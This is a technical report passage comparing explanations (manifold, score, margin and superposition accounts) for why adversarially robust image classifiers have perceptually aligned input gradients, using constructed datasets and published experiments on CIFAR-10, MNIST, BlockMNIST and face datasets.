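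Robust networks are usually less accurate, which can distort comparisons of average gradients. In the adversarially trained Swin Transformer, loss gradients were much longer at misclassified images than at correctly classified ones, so the average norm depends partly on the error rate. Gradients of the predicted class also show the wrong class whenever the prediction is wrong. Comparing only images that every network classifies correctly removes both problems, although these images will be easier than average.

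### What to report

A comparison of input gradients is much easier to interpret if it states:

- the output and class behind the gradient, and whether it was taken before or after the softmax
- the pixel range, the normalisation constants, and the attack radius in pixel values
- the gradient's length separately from its direction, and the result of the logit-rescaling check
- the alignment with the image both with and without centring
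- any resizing of images, gradients or references, and the rule for scaling, clipping and signs in the figures
- for a score reference, the denoiser, the noise level, how it was chosen, and whether the input was clean or noisy
- for a tangent space, the autoencoder, its code length, the chance level, and the spread across retrained autoencoders
- the results for an edge map, a blurred standard gradient and spectrum-matched random vectors
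- the architecture, pooling and activation function of each network, and its accuracy on the images used

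## On which constructed datasets do the accounts predict different gradients?

The manifold, the density and the widest possible margin of a constructed dataset all follow from the rules that generate it. For photographs, researchers have to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can favour one account. The four datasets below separate quantities that are hard to separate in photographs. Calculations, predictions and test designs without a named source are original to this report.

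| Dataset | Manifold account | Strong score account | Weak score account | Maximum input-space margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class on its own parallel sheet | Gradient along the sheets | Logit gradient of the image's own class along its sheet, or zero | Across the sheets | Across the sheets |
| A distractor that varies independently | Absent (signal manifold) or allowed (data manifold) | Present in logit gradients | Absent | Absent |
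| Same positions, different frequencies | No prediction | Gradient turns | Gradient turns | Gradient stays fixed |
| Image moved off a shared flat manifold by u | Almost nothing off the manifold | An added −u/σ² in logit gradients | Nothing off the manifold | Nothing off the manifold |

### Classes on two parallel sheets

Suppose the images of class + lie on one flat sheet and those of class − on a parallel sheet, a distance of 2 away. Positions along the sheets have the same distribution in both classes, so only the direction across them carries information about the label. Let t be the position in that direction, with t = 1 for class + and t = −1 for class −. With noise of standard deviation σ, the log odds are 2t/σ², so their gradient points straight across the sheets and has length 2/σ². The boundary with the largest margin is t = 0, and its normal points in the same direction.

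The tangent fraction of this gradient is 0, which is below chance. To classify both sheets correctly, a classifier has to change its output between them, and changing it along them does not help. The simple claim that robust gradients lie in the tangent space of the data manifold therefore fails on this dataset, which can be shown without training a network. An experiment to confirm this should use the gradient of the difference between the two logits, because the gradient of the logit for the image's own class has no component perpendicular to the sheets, as in the three-input example.

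Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, measured gradient directions on a curved version of this dataset. Their two classes are concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, lying in a plane within a higher-dimensional space. At each point on a circle, the directions at right angles to the circle form the normal space, which has up to 500 dimensions. They attacked trained networks with a single ℓ2 step along the loss gradient and recorded how often the step came within 10 degrees of the normal space. The last column below adds the share expected for random vectors.

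| Off-manifold directions | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random vectors within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The gradients are clearly normal to the circles when there are few off-manifold directions. With 100 such directions, they barely differ from random vectors, and with 500 they are close to normal less often than random vectors are. Counting all normal directions together is also a problem, because only the radial direction separates the circles. The others are empty, and any sensitivity left over in them from initialisation would also count as normal. A repeat of the experiment should record the radial part separately.

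Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also built a flat version with two parallel planes. They trained networks on it against ℓ2 attacks of radius 1, the distance from each plane to the boundary halfway between them. Smaller attacks still succeeded, and they became easier to find as the number of off-manifold directions grew. Training on 6,498 points instead of 450 helped but did not solve the problem. An adversarially trained network may therefore be far from the maximum margin even on a dataset this simple, so an experimenter has to measure the distance to the boundary rather than infer it from the training radius.

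Bordt and colleagues proved a related result for a single connected manifold, a closed curve that runs along the edges of a cube in any number of dimensions above one. The curve crosses from x₁ = −½ to x₁ = ½, takes a step in another coordinate, crosses back, takes a step in a third coordinate, and so on. Half of its length is parallel to x₁ and half is perpendicular to it. The label is the sign of x₁, and the data leave out a small gap where x₁ lies between −δ and δ.

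They then show that the following function, up to a constant factor, has the largest possible normalised margin for a very wide network with one hidden layer:

max(x₁ + δ, 0) − max(−x₁ + δ, 0).

At every data point, only one of the two terms is active, and the gradient is the same multiple of (1, 0, …, 0). This vector lies in the tangent space on the stretches that cross between the classes and is perpendicular to it on the others. After the corners are rounded off, each case covers more than 49% of the data, although the classifier makes no test errors. The classifier also withstands every ℓ2 attack shorter than δ, so there is no clear reason why adversarial training at such a radius would raise the tangent fraction.

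A supporter of the manifold account could reply that it concerns natural images, where a continuous series of realistic pictures may connect the classes. This is reasonable, but it turns a general explanation into a claim about particular datasets. A supporter could also appeal to the signal manifold. On the parallel sheets, the signal is the coordinate t, and the gradient is confined to it, as Srinivas and colleagues' theorem requires. But t takes only two values, so the signal has no tangent directions, and "on the signal manifold" can only mean "in the signal pixels".

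Bordt and colleagues give a third reply. They regard tangency as necessary for a gradient to explain a decision, so a gradient normal to the data manifold is not an explanation even if it correctly describes the network. People's judgements could test this view on a dataset of digits generated by a decoder from a ten-number code, with a light or dark square added in one corner. The label is the square's shade, regardless of the digit. An accurate robust network's gradient should show a clean square and have a tangent fraction of 0. If people say that this gradient highlights the relevant object, the perception hypothesis is false for the data manifold.

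The tangent spaces in this test have to be computed from the recipe that generates the pictures. An autoencoder trained on the finished pictures might use one of its code numbers for the shade of the square and produce greys that never occur in the data. Its estimated tangent space would then include the direction that changes the square's shade, and the tangent fraction could rise to nearly 1 without any change in the classifier.

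### A distractor that varies independently

Suppose each picture contains a digit, which determines the label, and a distractor in separate pixels that is independent of both the label and the digit. Every class score then has the same entries at the distractor pixels. If a distractor pixel's value x is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, its entry is (m − x)/(v + σ²). With v = 1 and σ = 0.5, a pixel one unit above its mean has an entry of −0.8.

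The strong score account predicts nonzero entries on the distractor in the logit gradients. These entries cancel in log-probability gradients, so the weak score account and the signal-manifold account predict no gradient on the distractor. A maximum-margin classifier's gradient would also be zero there, because sensitivity to the distractor makes the gradient longer without moving the classes apart. Etmann and colleagues' version of the margin account predicts that the gradient resembles the whole image, so it should copy the distractor too.

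BlockMNIST, the dataset by Shah and colleagues, comes close to this design. Each picture stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. The signal block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, and the null block holds a square patch with lines through it. Standard and ℓ2 adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' logit gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The result was the same for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten.

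Shah and colleagues attribute the marks in the null block to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one picture also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures. They tested this by always putting the digit at the top. The standard networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block, so the marks had depended on the digit's changing position. The marks can correctly describe how the output would respond if strokes of a digit began to appear in the null block, but they will mislead someone who reads the map as a list of evidence in this picture.

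SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an image, still marked the null block in standard networks at all three noise levels that Shah and colleagues tried. Since a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, smoothing a standard network after training affects this leakage differently from adversarial training, even if both reduce static.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) offers a possible cause of the leakage. It finds that when each class is made up of several clusters, gradient descent leads two-layer ReLU networks to rely on an average of the clusters' features. It also proves that such a network can reach optimal robustness if its training labels identify the individual features. One could test this on BlockMNIST by training without attacks on four labels, one for each combination of digit and position. If the leakage disappears, finer labels are enough to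 make gradients specific to the picture without adversarial training.

BlockMNIST is less useful for testing the strong score account because its patch is the same in every picture. Once the blocks' order is clear, a perfect denoiser would return a clean patch unchanged, so the class score there is zero. The strong account therefore predicts, as the others do, that the gradient should be blank in the null block. Bordt and colleagues cite BlockMNIST as a case where the tangent space is a poor guide to what matters for the label. That would be right if the patch varied, but the tangent space contains no changes to a fixed patch.

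Srinivas and colleagues used a similar dataset to support the signal-manifold account. Each image contains an MNIST digit and a fixed letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another against ℓ2 attacks, then added noise to the digit or the letter. Both networks were less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

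This supports their hypothesis that robust training reduces sensitivity to distractors, but the letter is a weak distractor. It never varies in the training data, so it is easier to ignore than the changing backgrounds of photographs. The strong score account also predicts that, at a clean picture, the gradient is blank over the letter. Noise η on the letter would lower every log class density by the same amount, ‖η‖²/(2σ²), which cancels in the softmax. Srinivas and colleagues define the network's output as a vector of probabilities, so their measurement can't detect this change.

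A better distractor would be a second handwritten digit, chosen at random from 2 to 9, with the signal digit still a 0 or a 1. A denoiser trained only on the distractor digits can then estimate the class score on the distractor pixels, preferably at noisy inputs. If a robust network's logit gradients match the class score on the signal digit but are near zero on the distractor, the strong score account is wrong. If the network's probabilities are close to optimal, a strong distractor pattern in the log-probability gradient would count against both the weak score account and the signal-manifold account.

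An input can be independent of the label and still need a nonzero weight, as in the earlier example of fur and lighting. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z is the label and η is noise unrelated to it. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the label, but x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. The example is also a counterexample to Srinivas and colleagues' claim that a linear model has the lowest squared error when every input uncorrelated with the label has zero weight.

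Noise training weakens a suppressor without removing it. If z is 1 or −1 and η is Gaussian with variance v, the optimal weights under noise are proportional to (v + σ², −v). For v = 1, the second weight is −0.8 times the first at σ = 0.5, −0.5 times at σ = 1 and −0.2 times at σ = 2. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) also describes how, in linear models, the need to cancel a structured distractor largely determines the direction of the weights, while unstructured Gaussian noise moves it closer to the signal. A robust gradient can therefore focus more on the signal even when the Bayes-optimal gradient still includes the distractor.

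*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) still uses the signal-manifold account to suggest why attackers can reconstruct faces more easily from robust classifiers, whose gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth. A dataset with a suppressor would show whether such gradients follow the signal or any feature that helps predict the label.

### Same positions, different frequencies

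In the third dataset, the data points stay fixed and only their frequencies change. In two dimensions, class + consists of the point (1, 0) with frequency q and (1, 2) with frequency 1 − q. Class − is its reflection through the origin, with (−1, 0) at frequency q and (−1, −2) at frequency 1 − q.

The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the positions of the points, so it stays the same when q changes. The closest points of opposite classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0 and the maximum-margin gradient always points along the horizontal axis. The manifold account makes no prediction, because it only restricts the gradient to a set of directions.

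The score accounts do predict a change. At the origin, the gradient of the log odds under noise follows from the denoising formula:

1. The point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the origin and (1, 2) at distance √5. If the noisy input is at the origin and the class is +, the chance r that it came from (1, 2) satisfies r/(1 − r) = ((1 − q)/q) · exp(−2/σ²).
2. The expected clean point for class + is then (1, 2r), and for class − it is (−1, −2r).
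3. The gradient is their difference divided by σ², or (2, 4r)/σ². Its angle to the horizontal has tangent 2r.

| Training noise σ | Angle at q = 0.9 | Angle at q = 0.5 | Angle at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004° | 0.04° | 0.3° |
| 1 | 2° | 13° | 48° |
| 2 | 7° | 37° | 59° |

At σ = 1, changing the frequencies turns the gradient by 46 degrees, which should be easy to measure. At σ = 0.5, it turns the gradient by only a third of a degree, because an input at the origin almost certainly came from the nearer point whatever the value of q. Seeing no rotation at this noise level would therefore not help decide which account is right.

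The result also depends on where the gradient is measured. At (1, 1), halfway between the two points of class +, the angle at σ = 0.5 still changes from 6 to 42 degrees. The classifier is almost certain there, so its log-probability gradient is tiny, and the gradient of the difference between the two logits is better to measure.

This dataset can also separate noise training from adversarial training, which gave the same directions in the linear Gaussian example. If adversarial training with a radius below 1 converges to the largest normalised margin over all attacked points, the result doesn't depend on q. Noise training with σ = 1 should instead give the angles in the table. Before convergence, the more frequent points have more influence on the weights, and this can fade slowly, so the experiment should track the angle throughout training. A strong gradient-norm penalty would also rotate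 the gradient. In a linear classifier, it pushes the weights towards the difference between the class means, which is at 11 degrees for q = 0.9 and 61 degrees for q = 0.1. The angle therefore has to match at several noise levels, not just rotate, to show that the score is correct.

The closest existing evidence comes from Kim, Seo and Jeon's experiment on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset. As Shah and colleagues describe it, the decision boundaries of robust networks aligned better with the line between the class means, which depends on frequencies. Shah and colleagues warn that this pattern doesn't hold in general beyond two dimensions. Changing the frequencies while keeping the positions fixed would separate the accounts, but the experiment didn't do this.

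If an adversarially trained network's gradient does not turn as q changes, the weak score account fails as an explanation of adversarial training, even if noise-trained networks match the table. If the gradient turns by the predicted amount and keeps that direction as training continues, the maximum-margin account fails. The problem has only two inputs, so a researcher can compare the whole gradient field with the formula and spot the small ripples that cross-entropy training can leave.

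### Inputs moved off a shared flat manifold

In the last dataset, all classes lie in the same flat subspace, and the label depends on the position within it. Take an image x in the subspace and add a change u at right angles to it. With noise of standard deviation σ, the density of each class at x + u is its density within the subspace times a bell curve in u. The class score therefore gains the part

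−u/σ²,

which points back to the subspace and has length ‖u‖/σ². For ‖u‖ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the length is 4.

The strong score account predicts this restoring part in every logit gradient. The part is the same for all classes, so it cancels in the log-probability gradient. The weak score account predicts no gradient component off the subspace. The manifold account predicts almost none in either gradient. A maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the subspace, so its gradient has no such component either. If the logit gradient resembles the image, as Etmann and colleagues propose, it should contain a positive multiple of u, whereas the strong score account predicts a negative one.

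Because the restoring part can dominate a class score, Bordt and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's implicit density with p(x|i)/p(x) instead of p(x|i). Dividing by p(x) removes the restoring part, which re-establishes the link between scores and tangency but also replaces the strong score account with something close to the weak one.

In high dimensions, the strong account predicts a gradient with a very large component off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues report that 86 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, capture 90% of the variance of MNIST. Projecting the 784-pixel digits onto these components gives a flat manifold with 698 directions perpendicular to it. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy digit is 13 units from the subspace, and the restoring part of the class score has a length of about 53. The part within the subspace has a typical length of at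 most 19. If the logit gradient equaled the class score, its tangent fraction would be about 0.33 or less, no higher than a random vector's. The manifold account predicts a value close to 1.

Standard networks are unsuitable for this test because they are never trained on inputs off the subspace. Their gradients off the subspace can also contain a part left over from initialisation. Melamed and colleagues proved that, in a two-layer network with enough off-subspace directions, a single direction, with its sign and length adjusted, can flip the prediction at any data point. This direction comes from the untrained parts of the weights, so it does not reflect a density.

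Measuring the gradient at both x + u and x − u distinguishes a restoring part from such a leftover. The restoring part reverses when u does, while a leftover stays the same as long as the same hidden units are active, so half the difference between the two gradients, projected onto u, isolates the restoring part. The change u should point in a random direction and be too short to alter the prediction. According to a summary by Melamed and colleagues, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that a trained classifier's decision boundary stays close to the data manifold, so even small changes can cross it.

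Initialisation may matter less in networks trained on real images. On four image datasets, Shah and colleagues found that gradients after standard training were at least ten times as large as the gradients before training, and uncorrelated with them. This is evidence against initial weights that training left unchanged being the main source of static. They could still contribute, because training also changes which hidden units are active and how much weight each one gets, which could hide a correlation.

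Results on flat data have so far been closer to the manifold account's prediction. Melamed and colleagues trained small networks on 25 points in a plane within three-dimensional space. With smaller initial weights or with weight decay, the decision boundary became almost perpendicular to the plane, so the gradient at the boundary must have been almost tangent to the plane. But a boundary depends on the difference between logits, where the restoring part cancels, and these networks were not trained on noise. The result therefore does not test the strong score account.

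A decisive version of the experiment would train one network on noisy, projected digits with cross-entropy alone and another as a joint energy-based model, which explicitly fits a density to the logits. The second network is a positive control, since its logit gradients should contain a restoring part if the measurement works. If they do, but the first network's logit gradients don't even though it classifies noisy digits accurately, the strong score account is wrong for noise training. If the classifier's log-probability gradient keeps a large off-subspace part however strong the robust training is, the manifold account's training hypothesis is wrong even on flat data, where it should be easiest to satisfy.

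## Which results on natural images favour one account over another?

Experiments on photographs can show how alignment changes with the strength of robust training, the amount of data or the training target, and the accounts don't all predict the same changes. However, these experiments can't compare a gradient with the exact vector an account predicts.

### Similarity to the score rises, then falls

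Srinivas and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the similarity between gradients and the estimated score rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at a moderate strength and then fell. They saw this pattern with all three training methods, and also with adversarial training on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, where the networks trained most heavily for robustness lost accuracy as well as similarity. On full-size ImageNet, they used ready-made robust networks and saw only the rise.

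They distinguish three regimes, which match the sensitivity curves described earlier. Networks before the peak are "weakly robust", those around it are "Bayes-aligned", and those past it are "excessively robust". The excessively robust networks have lost sensitivity along the manifold and, with it, their accuracy.

If larger margins bring better alignment and margins keep growing as training gets stronger, alignment should keep improving rather than peak. But the experiment measured responses to random perturbations, not distances to the decision boundary, so a supporter of the margin account can reply that margins may have peaked too. Training can lower a gradient-norm penalty by shrinking all the logits, which doesn't move the boundary. In adversarial training, the radius can become too large for any classifier to withstand. If two classes sit at −1 and 1 on a line and the attacker can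 move each point by 1.5, the best response is to give both classes a probability of one half everywhere, which leaves no boundary. Misclassified images also count as negative distances, so the median signed margin is below zero once accuracy drops under 50%.

The manifold account explains the loss of accuracy better than it explains the loss of similarity. In the earlier three-input example, the tangent fraction never falls as the training noise σ increases. It is 0.97 at σ = 0.5 and approaches 0.999 as σ grows without limit.

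The score account predicts a peak in that example. The cosine with the score difference at σ = 0.5 is 1.00 when the training noise is 0.5, 0.99 when it is 1, and 0.98 when it is very high. The fall is small, but it suggests a check on real images. If the score account is right, estimating the score at a higher noise level should move the peak towards higher training noise. Without that check, the peak is only mild evidence for the score account, because a network that can hardly tell the classes apart would probably have poor gradients whichever account is right.

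### Small attack radii are enough

In 2020, Gunjan Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks against attacks of small radius. According to Ganz and colleagues, these networks had perceptually aligned gradients even though they were not highly robust, and they lost only a little accuracy on unaltered pictures. This result weakens the margin account, which needs a large distance to the boundary to force the gradient to align.

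*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) studies attacks that reconstruct recognisable faces from a face classifier by searching through an image generator's outputs. It makes the point more precise by measuring tangent fractions, as Peng and colleagues define them, for the gradient of the attacker's loss. The training methods include ordinary adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks and a reversed version that keeps the network accurate but makes it as easy to fool as possible.

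| Training | FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | CelebA, ResNet-152 | CelebA, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed adversarial | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Standard | 0.144 | 0.220 | 0.158 | 0.214 |
| Adversarial, smaller radius | 0.420 | 0.490 | 0.447 | 0.481 |
| Adversarial, larger radius | 0.393 | 0.408 | 0.514 | 0.512 |

The radii were 0.01 and 0.031 on FaceScrub, and 0.0025 and 0.01 on CelebA. The smallest is about a twelfth of the usual benchmark radius of 8/255, yet it nearly tripled the ResNet's tangent fraction. Quadrupling that radius raised the fraction only a little more. The manifold account can explain this jump if even weak attacks exploit most off-manifold sensitivity. In the three-input example, the gradient also turned at a small radius, about 0.05, which is far below the distance between the classes along the signal.

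The best defence of the margin account is that "small" is relative. Against attacks of radius 0.0025, the standard CelebA ResNet kept 3.6% accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 63.8%, so the boundary had moved a long way compared with where it started. Neither network classified any images correctly at radius 0.031.

On FaceScrub, the larger radius lowered the tangent fraction in both architectures. The ResNet became more robust to large attacks even as its gradients became less tangent, with its accuracy under attacks of radius 0.031 rising from 0.2% to 12.8%. The drop in tangent fraction resembles the fall that Srinivas and colleagues found, but the tangent fraction uses neither LPIPS nor a score estimate. With only two radii per dataset, though, the drop could be an accident of training.

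The networks with reversed adversarial training let us separately test the manifold account's claim that accuracy barely constrains off-manifold sensitivity. On FaceScrub, the ResNet trained this way was 94.1% accurate, against 94.3% for the standard one, although its tangent fraction was about a seventh as large. A network can evidently have much more off-manifold sensitivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

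All of these figures refer to the generator's manifold, which is not the data manifold. The generator learned from a separate collection of faces, and the measurements were made on the attacker's reconstructions, not on photographs. The tangent spaces can be computed directly, as in MNIST32, but the reconstructions differ from one network to the next. According to the paper, the value depends on the generator, the attacker's loss and the path of the attack. By the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, a high fraction is equivalent to insensitivity to small off-manifold noise, so the table describes what adversarial training does without explaining why.

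Peng and colleagues also raised the alignment without training anything, by averaging the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the picture. This helps explain why SmoothGrad's maps are cleaner, and it limits the idea that static is left over from initialisation. Averaging would not remove a leftover part that was the same at neighbouring pictures, so at least some of the off-manifold gradient must change quickly between them.

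### Training towards chosen directions

Ganz and colleagues reversed the usual experiment. They trained on unaltered images only, with the loss

L(x, y) + λ Σᵢ (1 − cos(∇fᵢ(x), g(x, i))),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i and g(x, i) is a target direction chosen in advance. The cosine ignores length, so the extra term doesn't directly reward short gradients. They tried four targets:

- **One image:** an arbitrary training image of class i, minus x.
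- **Class mean:** the average image of class i, sometimes rescaled, minus x.
- **Nearest neighbour:** the image closest to x among a limited sample from class i, minus x.
- **Score-based:** the class score minus the overall score, from a diffusion model at a medium noise level.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention instead of convolutions. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

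| Training | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, attacked (%) | ViT, clean (%) | ViT, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 |
| One image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 78.06 | 15.47 |
| Class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 78.98 | 13.73 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 79.00 | 13.91 |
| Score-based | 78.56 | 55.39 | 85.75 | 61.02 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.79 | 60.82 | 72.81 | 42.99 |

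The score-based target did best on both architectures, but this does not cleanly favour the score account, because the first three targets are also scores, of very crude densities. If r is the picture a target points to, the vector r − x is the score of a round bell curve centred on r. The class-mean target therefore corresponds to a round bell curve centred on each class's average picture. The one-image target centres the curve on an arbitrary example, and the nearest-neighbour target corresponds to a narrow bell curve around every sampled image.

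The experiment compares density models of different quality. If the quality of the density were the deciding factor, one arbitrary picture per class should be a poor target. On the ResNet, that target gave 46.63%, about the same as the class mean and more than three quarters of the adversarial training result. On the transformer, the crude targets gave much less, and the score account looks far stronger.

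On the ResNet, the nearest-neighbour target gave the least robustness of the four, which is hard for the other two accounts to explain. The margin account predicts that this target should work well, because the difference between an image and its nearest neighbour in another class is normal to the widest-margin boundary between them. The manifold account predicts that it should at least beat the other crude targets, because a short line between two points on a curved surface lies closer to the tangent space than a long one. The best defence of both accounts is that CIFAR-10 images are far apart in pixel space and the neighbours came from a limited sample, so the "nearest" image may have been too distant to indicate either a tangent direction or a good boundary.

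Ganz and colleagues also weighted the extra term differently, using λ = 0.2 for the crude targets and 1.5 for the score-based one on the ResNet, and 0.1 and 3 on the transformer. They chose the best value for each target, so the larger weights suggest that the score-based target was easier to combine with accurate classification. The weak score account predicts this, since a Bayes-optimal classifier has exactly such gradients. On the transformer, the score-based target also raised clean accuracy by five points. But the diffusion model may have supplied useful information about the images, and Ganz and colleagues suggest that the extra term keeps the transformer from overfitting.

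Their other controls support a link between alignment and robustness but provide little evidence about its cause. Raising λ improved both the generated images and robustness. Adding the term to ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy from 60.82% to 61.73% under ℓ2 attacks, and from 19.63% to 23.52% under ℓ∞ attacks, which the network had not been trained against. In a toy dataset whose points all lie on one straight line, using the nearest-neighbour target moved the boundary away from the data and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.5%. Because every neighbour lies along that line, the target is both tangent to the manifold and normal to the widest-margin boundary, so this result can't separate the two accounts.

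A more informative control would replace each class's picture with a meaningless target, such as a fixed, smooth random pattern. If a ResNet trained this way reached close to 47% accuracy under attack, a steady direction would matter more than what the direction depicts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' results already suggest this, since training a network towards edge maps, which don't depend on the class, also made it robust.

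### Robust networks with poor gradients

The same work also reports results on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images of 96 by 96 pixels. An ℓ2 adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 54.99% of the test images correctly, and 46.04% under attack. It therefore kept 84% of its correct answers, compared with 70% for the corresponding CIFAR-10 network. Yet Ganz and colleagues describe the alignment of their adversarially trained STL networks as minimal, judging by the images that large targeted attacks produced.

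If distance to the boundary were enough to produce good gradients, these networks should have had them. On the score account, they did not because 5,000 images are too few to learn a density from. Consistent with this, the network trained towards score-based targets had better gradients and kept 65.96% accuracy under attack.

A defender of the margin account can answer that an attack of length 0.5 is a third as strong per pixel on a 96-by-96 picture as on a 32-by-32 one, so the two percentages don't describe comparable margins. A classifier that is wrong almost half the time may also have poor gradients for reasons unrelated to any of the accounts. Training CIFAR-10 networks on 5,000 and 50,000 images and comparing them at equal distances from the boundary would remove the first problem.

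### A perceptual manifold is not a data manifold

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) seems to contradict the manifold account outright. It reports that the images that even very robust networks confidently recognise share few of their main directions of variation with natural images.

The researchers counted a picture as part of a class's perceptual manifold if the network gave that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the log-probability uphill until the network was confident. They measured how many directions the samples vary in using the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10.

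For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust of the 18 networks tested, it was about 250, compared with about 10 for the natural images of one class. The researchers also compared the directions that account for 90% of the variance of natural images with an equal number of main directions of the samples. The overlap was at chance for standard networks and slightly above chance for the most robust ones.

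This is weak evidence about whether gradients are tangent to the data manifold, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose every real picture has x₂ = 0.5, and the network's output depends only on x₁ and is confident when x₁ exceeds 0.95. Its gradient lies entirely along the manifold, so its tangent fraction is 1. Gradient ascent from random static changes x₁ until it reaches 0.95 but leaves x₂ at its random starting value. The samples therefore vary almost entirely in x₂, the off-manifold direction, and their overlap with the real data is close to zero. Gradient ascent on a network that ignores off-manifold noise doesn't remove that noise, so the manifold account should predict a low overlap here.

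The fall in the participation ratio needs a different explanation. Robust networks required longer climbs. The squared distance from the starting static reached about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension, more than the 512 expected between two random pictures. When every pixel is kept between 0 and 1, a climb that long overwrites much of the static. The margin account predicts longer climbs most directly, but any account in which robust networks need larger changes can explain them.

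When used to generate images, a network with 43.21% accuracy under attack produced only noise-like pictures, while one with 71.07% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but not a recognisable picture for every class. Santurkar and colleagues got recognisable pictures more reliably, but they started from blurry seeds that already varied in ways natural images do, so some of the realism attributed to robust gradients may come from the seeds.

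### Superposition as a fourth candidate

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that networks are fragile because of how they store information. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a texture or a shape, that a network represents as a direction in its internal activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can store 100 features if few are present at once. Storing more features than units is called superposition. It makes the directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, and their combined effect changes the feature that matters for the classification.

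Gorton and Lewis tested this with a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer, the network stored more of them in superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. For real images, they used ImageNet ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and fitted sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. The more robust the network, the more accurately a fixed number of features reconstructed its activations. In one set of autoencoders, attacked images activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images.

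They did not measure input gradients, but their small network implies a prediction about them. If the weight vector of feature j is wⱼ, the gradient of the reconstructed feature i has the entry wᵢ·wⱼ at input j, as long as the output is active. For n features of length 1 spread as evenly as possible over m units, the gradient's squared length is n/m. Feature i contributes 1 of this, so its share is m/n. With 100 features in 20 units, the share is 20%, and it would rise to 50% if adversarial training cut the number of stored features to 40. On this account, the static in a standard gradient is a mixture of many real but irrelevant features, and robust training makes the gradient object-like by removing them.

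The prediction differs from the manifold account's because irrelevant features need not lie off the data manifold. Superposition could therefore fall, and the gradient become more specific, without any change in the tangent fraction. Since adversarial training does raise the tangent fraction, the superposition account needs the further assumption that slightly activating many absent features at once seldom produces a plausible version of the picture. This assumption is reasonable, but it makes the two accounts harder to tell apart.

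Varying network width separates the accounts more cleanly. If a wider network stores the same features with less overlap, standard training alone should give it clearer gradients. In the two-layer theory of Melamed and colleagues, the off-manifold part of the gradient left over from initialisation stays the same size as the network gets wider, provided the same share of units is active. However, a wider network might use the extra room to store more features instead of reducing their overlap.

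The evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to change superposition in a ResNet, so they infer superposition from the autoencoders' reconstruction error. They could think of no other reason for the lower error in robust networks, but a loss of information is also plausible. A robust network discards fine detail and is usually less accurate, so its activations may contain less information and be easier to compress, with or without superposition. Comparing robust networks with standard ones of equal accuracy would test this. A more direct test would use the autoencoder's features to decompose a standard network's gradient. If the static in the gradient breaks down into recognisable features of other objects, superposition explains something the other three accounts leave out.
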